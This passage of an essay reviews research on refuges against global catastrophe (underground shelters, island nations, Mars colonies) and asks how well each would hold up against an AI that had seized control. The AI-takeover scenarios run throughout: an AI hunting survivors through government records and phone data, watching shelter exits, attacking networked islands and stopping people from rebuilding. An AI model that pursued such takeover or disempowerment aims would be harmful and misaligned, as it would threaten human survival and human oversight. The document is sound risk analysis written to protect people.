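Such an AI could allow some recovery. Soares argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. That gives an AI a reason to stop them from making advanced computers, but little reason to care whether they have ploughs or steam engines. People might recover farming, cities and even some industry, but be unable to go further. They would have recovered a great deal by the definitions of collapse, but would still be permanently disempowered.

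If the AI eventually broke down, recovery could begin late, with fewer usable materials and less knowledge left. Wiblin mentions that cars can rust almost beyond recognition within decades, and Rodriguez expects modern books to last for hundreds of years only in some climates. People freed from an AI's control after 300 years would find concrete, glass and some usable steel, but few readable books unless they had been able to copy them in the meantime. Nobody alive would remember how any of the old technology worked.

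## Refuges: islands, shelters and their limits against AI

A refuge is a shelter, island or settlement kept so that some people survive a catastrophe that kills most others. Survivors would have a better chance of rebuilding if some of them had spent the disaster in a refuge stocked for the purpose. Most designers of refuges have planned for pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids, and the few who mention AI are mostly pessimistic.

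### Why a few survivors could matter

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argued for refuges from the way disasters vary in size. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event exceeds a severity s roughly follows a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

The smaller α is, the more of the total harm comes from the largest events. Hanson cites an α of 12 for the energy of windstorms, so gigantic windstorms practically never happen. He cites 0.41 for deaths in war. If the law holds at every size, an α below 1 means that most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars.

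No war has come close to killing everyone, so Hanson has to guess what happens at the top of the scale. If people differ little in their ability to survive, a disaster either leaves a large population or kills everybody, and the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If they differ a lot, because some are remote, rich or healthy, Hanson assumes that the number of deaths, D, levels off as it nears the total population, T:

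1/D = 1/S + 1/T

In Hanson's model, an event with a severity equal to the whole population kills only half of it, and the yearly chance that fewer than 100 people remain is about 1 in 500,000. Hanson assumes that human survival requires at least 100 people living near one another, because groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas.

A refuge matters only if people differ a lot in their ability to survive a disaster, since otherwise the number of survivors would almost never land near 100. If they do differ that much, the chance that fewer than L people survive is proportional to L^0.41, so halving the number of survivors needed cuts the risk by about 25%. Hanson suggests that stored sperm or similar technology might lower the number needed from 1,000 to 10, which he says would be like making such disasters fifty times rarer. By the same formula, it would be like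 making them only six or seven times rarer.

An AI that hunted survivors would be more like the case where people differ little in their ability to survive. A remote farmer is safer than a city dweller in a war because nobody takes the trouble to attack the farm, but an AI in control could attack it too. Hanson advises preventing that kind of disaster.

### What a shelter would need

Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, borrows the idea of a safety barrier from engineering. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways nobody foresaw, so they add independent barriers, each meant to contain a failure by itself. Jebari's barrier for humanity is a remote underground shelter with these features:

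- About 150 people aged 18 to 40 live there at all times, because a pathogen with a long incubation period could infect people before they fled to an empty shelter.
- The state drafts them at random, as for jury duty, and replaces them every year or so. Newcomers spend at least a few weeks in quarantine.
- The shelter has supplies for decades, with indoor crops, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor. One such design runs for 30 years without refuelling.
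- Its location is a state secret, and the occupants can seal it from inside. They might need a majority vote to open the door.

As a guide to the cost of a shelter, Jebari cites a missile submarine that carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even a shelter ten times as expensive would cost far less than a Moon colony.

Keeping the refuge secret seems hard with a yearly draft. After 30 years, about 4,500 former occupants would know something about it. People looking for food might never find them all, but an AI with access to government records and phone data could probably work out where they had been.

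*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the gold standard. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. It would need its own food, perhaps made chemically. This takes less energy than growing crops indoors, but the food may be less pleasant to eat. An underground refuge would overheat unless it could shed its waste heat into rock, groundwater or ice. That heat might also reveal its position to an AI with good sensors.

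### Which disasters leave a gap

According to Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when the people outside could not manage it alone. Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes proposed in the literature and found few that met the last two conditions.

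| Kind of disaster | Examples | Would a refuge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion | Hardly, because the people inside would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, because enough people survive elsewhere |
| Very long-term damage to the environment | Climate change, a nearby supernova | Very little |
| Intense destruction that only a refuge survives | A pandemic engineered to kill everyone | Possibly, but some isolated people would probably survive anyway |
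| Global food crisis | Nuclear winter, an asteroid | Possibly, if it is secret and well stocked |
| Social collapse | An extremely bad pandemic or war | Possibly, by keeping skilled people and supplies together |

Many people already live or work in something like a refuge. Switzerland has bunker places for its whole population, with several months of food, and the United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each able to stay submerged for more than 90 days. A new shelter would add almost nothing to the world's stock of people, food or skills. Beckstead thinks its most promising contributions are isolation and coordination, because scattered survivors might struggle to organise themselves, whereas a trained group could start work at once.

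Jebari would answer that a shelter also protects against disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead replies that unknown disasters will probably resemble the known ones, most of which do too much damage for a shelter to help or too little to require one. This is a reasonable default, but it offers little reassurance about AI, which is listed among the disasters that do too much damage.

### Islands

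A country that can close its borders could shelter millions of people instead of 150. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states with populations over 250,000, using published data on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. They repeated the comparison with 14 indices in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), where Australia scored 0.71 out of 1 and New Zealand 0.64.

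Their next study, *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), first assessed which of 38 islands could still produce 2,200 kcal per person a day after the largest nuclear war. Only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could. Boyd and Wilson then compared islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, social cohesion and defence. The table gives figures from their summary of the preprint, some of which changed slightly in the published version.

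| | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food after the largest war, kcal per person a day | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 |
| Energy self-sufficiency | 320% | 76% | 88% |
| Share of people using the internet | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Average rank among eight islands | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The average rank counts every factor equally, so internet use weighs as much as food. The ranking also measures advantages over other islands, which is an easy standard to meet. Boyd and Wilson studied New Zealand in detail and found that it could feed itself but relied on imported refined fuel and on components that nobody there could replace. If trade stopped, tractors, refrigeration and the power grid might fail one after another, until the country was farming with eighteenth-century methods.

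In *No Place to Hide?* (2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on where people would best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroids, pandemics and infrastructure loss from several causes. Australia came up most often as resilient, but they conclude that no place is a complete refuge. Australia may lead partly because a small group of authors wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand.

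The review does not cover AI, but its section on cyberattacks is relevant. Countries with older power grids may cope better because engineers can run them by hand, as they did in Ukraine after Russian attacks. Boyd and Wilson give islands credit for being online, which helps people coordinate in a nuclear winter but would give a hostile AI more ways to get into their systems.

### Three threats compared

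The table compares how well four kinds of refuge might protect people from a pandemic, a long infrastructure failure and an AI in control. Research supports much of the pandemic and infrastructure columns, but the AI column is inference.

| Refuge | Pandemic | Failure of infrastructure | AI in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed underground shelter | Strong, if newcomers bring no infection | Good while the reactor and spare parts last | Useful only until the AI finds it or supplies run out |
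| Large island | Good, if it closes its borders in time | Enough food, but short of fuel and parts | Poor, because the AI knows where it is |
| Remote people living off the land | Good against diseases that spread only between people | Hardly affected | Depends on whether the AI searches for them or wants their land |
| Moon or Mars colony | Strong | Poor while it needs supplies from Earth | Poor, because it is visible and depends on computers |

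The evidence for refuges is best for pandemics. During Covid-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 194.3 elsewhere, according to Jehn and colleagues. A refuge does not have to be an island. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia worked as refuges for the first two years of the pandemic. However, Covid-19 was mild compared with anything that could cause extinction, and both places kept trading throughout.

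Refuges work against a pandemic because the disease runs out of people to infect. After a nuclear war, soot leaves the stratosphere within about a decade, and after a solar storm, engineers can start repairing the grid. People in a refuge need only outlast the danger, and a 30-year power supply would usually be enough.

An AI in control might never stop being dangerous. It could search for the shelter, or watch the exits until the shelter's reactor ran down. If it froze or boiled the planet while building its own industry, the occupants would have no habitable surface to return to, even if the AI did not know they existed. Stronger walls and larger stores would only delay their deaths.

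Turchin and Green (2018), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, accept a similar limit. They recommend islands for natural or low-tech catastrophes that are "neither too large nor too small", which excludes most versions of an AI takeover. They also consider combining an island with underground shelters or submarines. That would help against tsunamis, which threaten islands, but an AI that could search the island could probably also search the shelters beneath it.

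### Mars as insurance

Some advocates of space settlement hope that distance would protect people from AI where shelters on Earth could not. In an exchange reported by Vanity Fair in 2017, Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that a Mars colony would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them to Mars.

The reply seems right for any AI that could run its own rockets. Machines need no air, food or protection on the eight- or nine-month journey, so they could reach Mars more easily than people could. Settlers would also rely on computers to keep their air breathable, and an AI might be able to attack those computers without sending a spacecraft. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI eventually turns other planets into machinery too.

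Off-world colonies also face problems unrelated to AI. Jebari scales up an estimate for a four-person Moon base to 80 people and gets about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, excluding the industry the colony would need to be self-sufficient. Nobody knows whether children could develop normally in the gravity of the Moon or Mars. Baum and colleagues suggest lowering the cost by adding refuges to missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or profit.

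Several speakers in the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed see AI as part of humanity's insurance against extinction. Two of them argue that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. The capsule would preserve a record of humanity, but *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct unless somebody used the DNA to create living people.

### What refuges could still do

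Many AI disasters would stop short of a takeover. Someone might use AI to design a plague, or an AI might wreck the grid and its own data centres in a failed bid for power. In Beckstead's table, these events would count as pandemics or social collapses, where a refuge might help. For a plague with a long incubation period, a shelter that people already occupied would be much safer than one they had to reach in time.

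Refuges would also make it harder to kill everyone. RAND found that isolated communities would force an AI to act again after its first attack, and a dozen hidden shelters would add to that work. This matters most if the AI is still weak, with few robots and a failing power supply, because it might stop working before it found them all.

The deterrent is limited, because an AI that wants power rather than extinction could ignore a few hundred people underground, though it might not ignore a group equipped to build a rival AI. Jebari wants the shelter stocked with manufacturing equipment and databases of science and technology, so that its occupants can rebuild industry quickly. Hanson would fill it with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers who bring their own tools. This group would take far longer to recover, perhaps 20,000 years, but would give an AI less reason to target them.

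### Whether the money does more in prevention

Beckstead guesses that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or on food and skills for survivors, would do more than refuges to prevent an unrecoverable catastrophe, but does not argue this in detail. Turchin's *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* treats survival as Plan B, for use if prevention fails, and compares measures by their chance of success, timing, opportunity cost and risk.

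Nobody knows the numbers needed to compare shelters with prevention for AI, but an invented example can illustrate the comparison. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that kills nearly everyone and then ends, that such a disaster has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, and that $20 billion of shelters would halve that 10%. The shelters would cut the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 25% chance of killing everyone, as Greenblatt estimates. Spending the $20 billion on prevention would reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount if it lowered the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9.8%. It would also save people who would have died in takeovers that left survivors, and prevent some cases of permanent disempowerment.

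On these figures, prevention looks like the better purchase, if money can buy even that small a reduction. But engineers know roughly how to build shelters, while nobody can be sure that another $20 billion of safety research would make a takeover less likely. The first shelter would probably also do more good than the tenth. So spending a modest amount on refuges could be sensible even for someone who thought prevention should get nearly all the money.

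Fuel reserves, spare parts and power grids that people can run by hand would be worth their cost in smaller disasters, such as an ordinary war or a long blackout. But Boyd and Wilson (2025) found that a draft government briefing on New Zealand's long-term resilience concentrated on familiar local hazards and left out global catastrophes.
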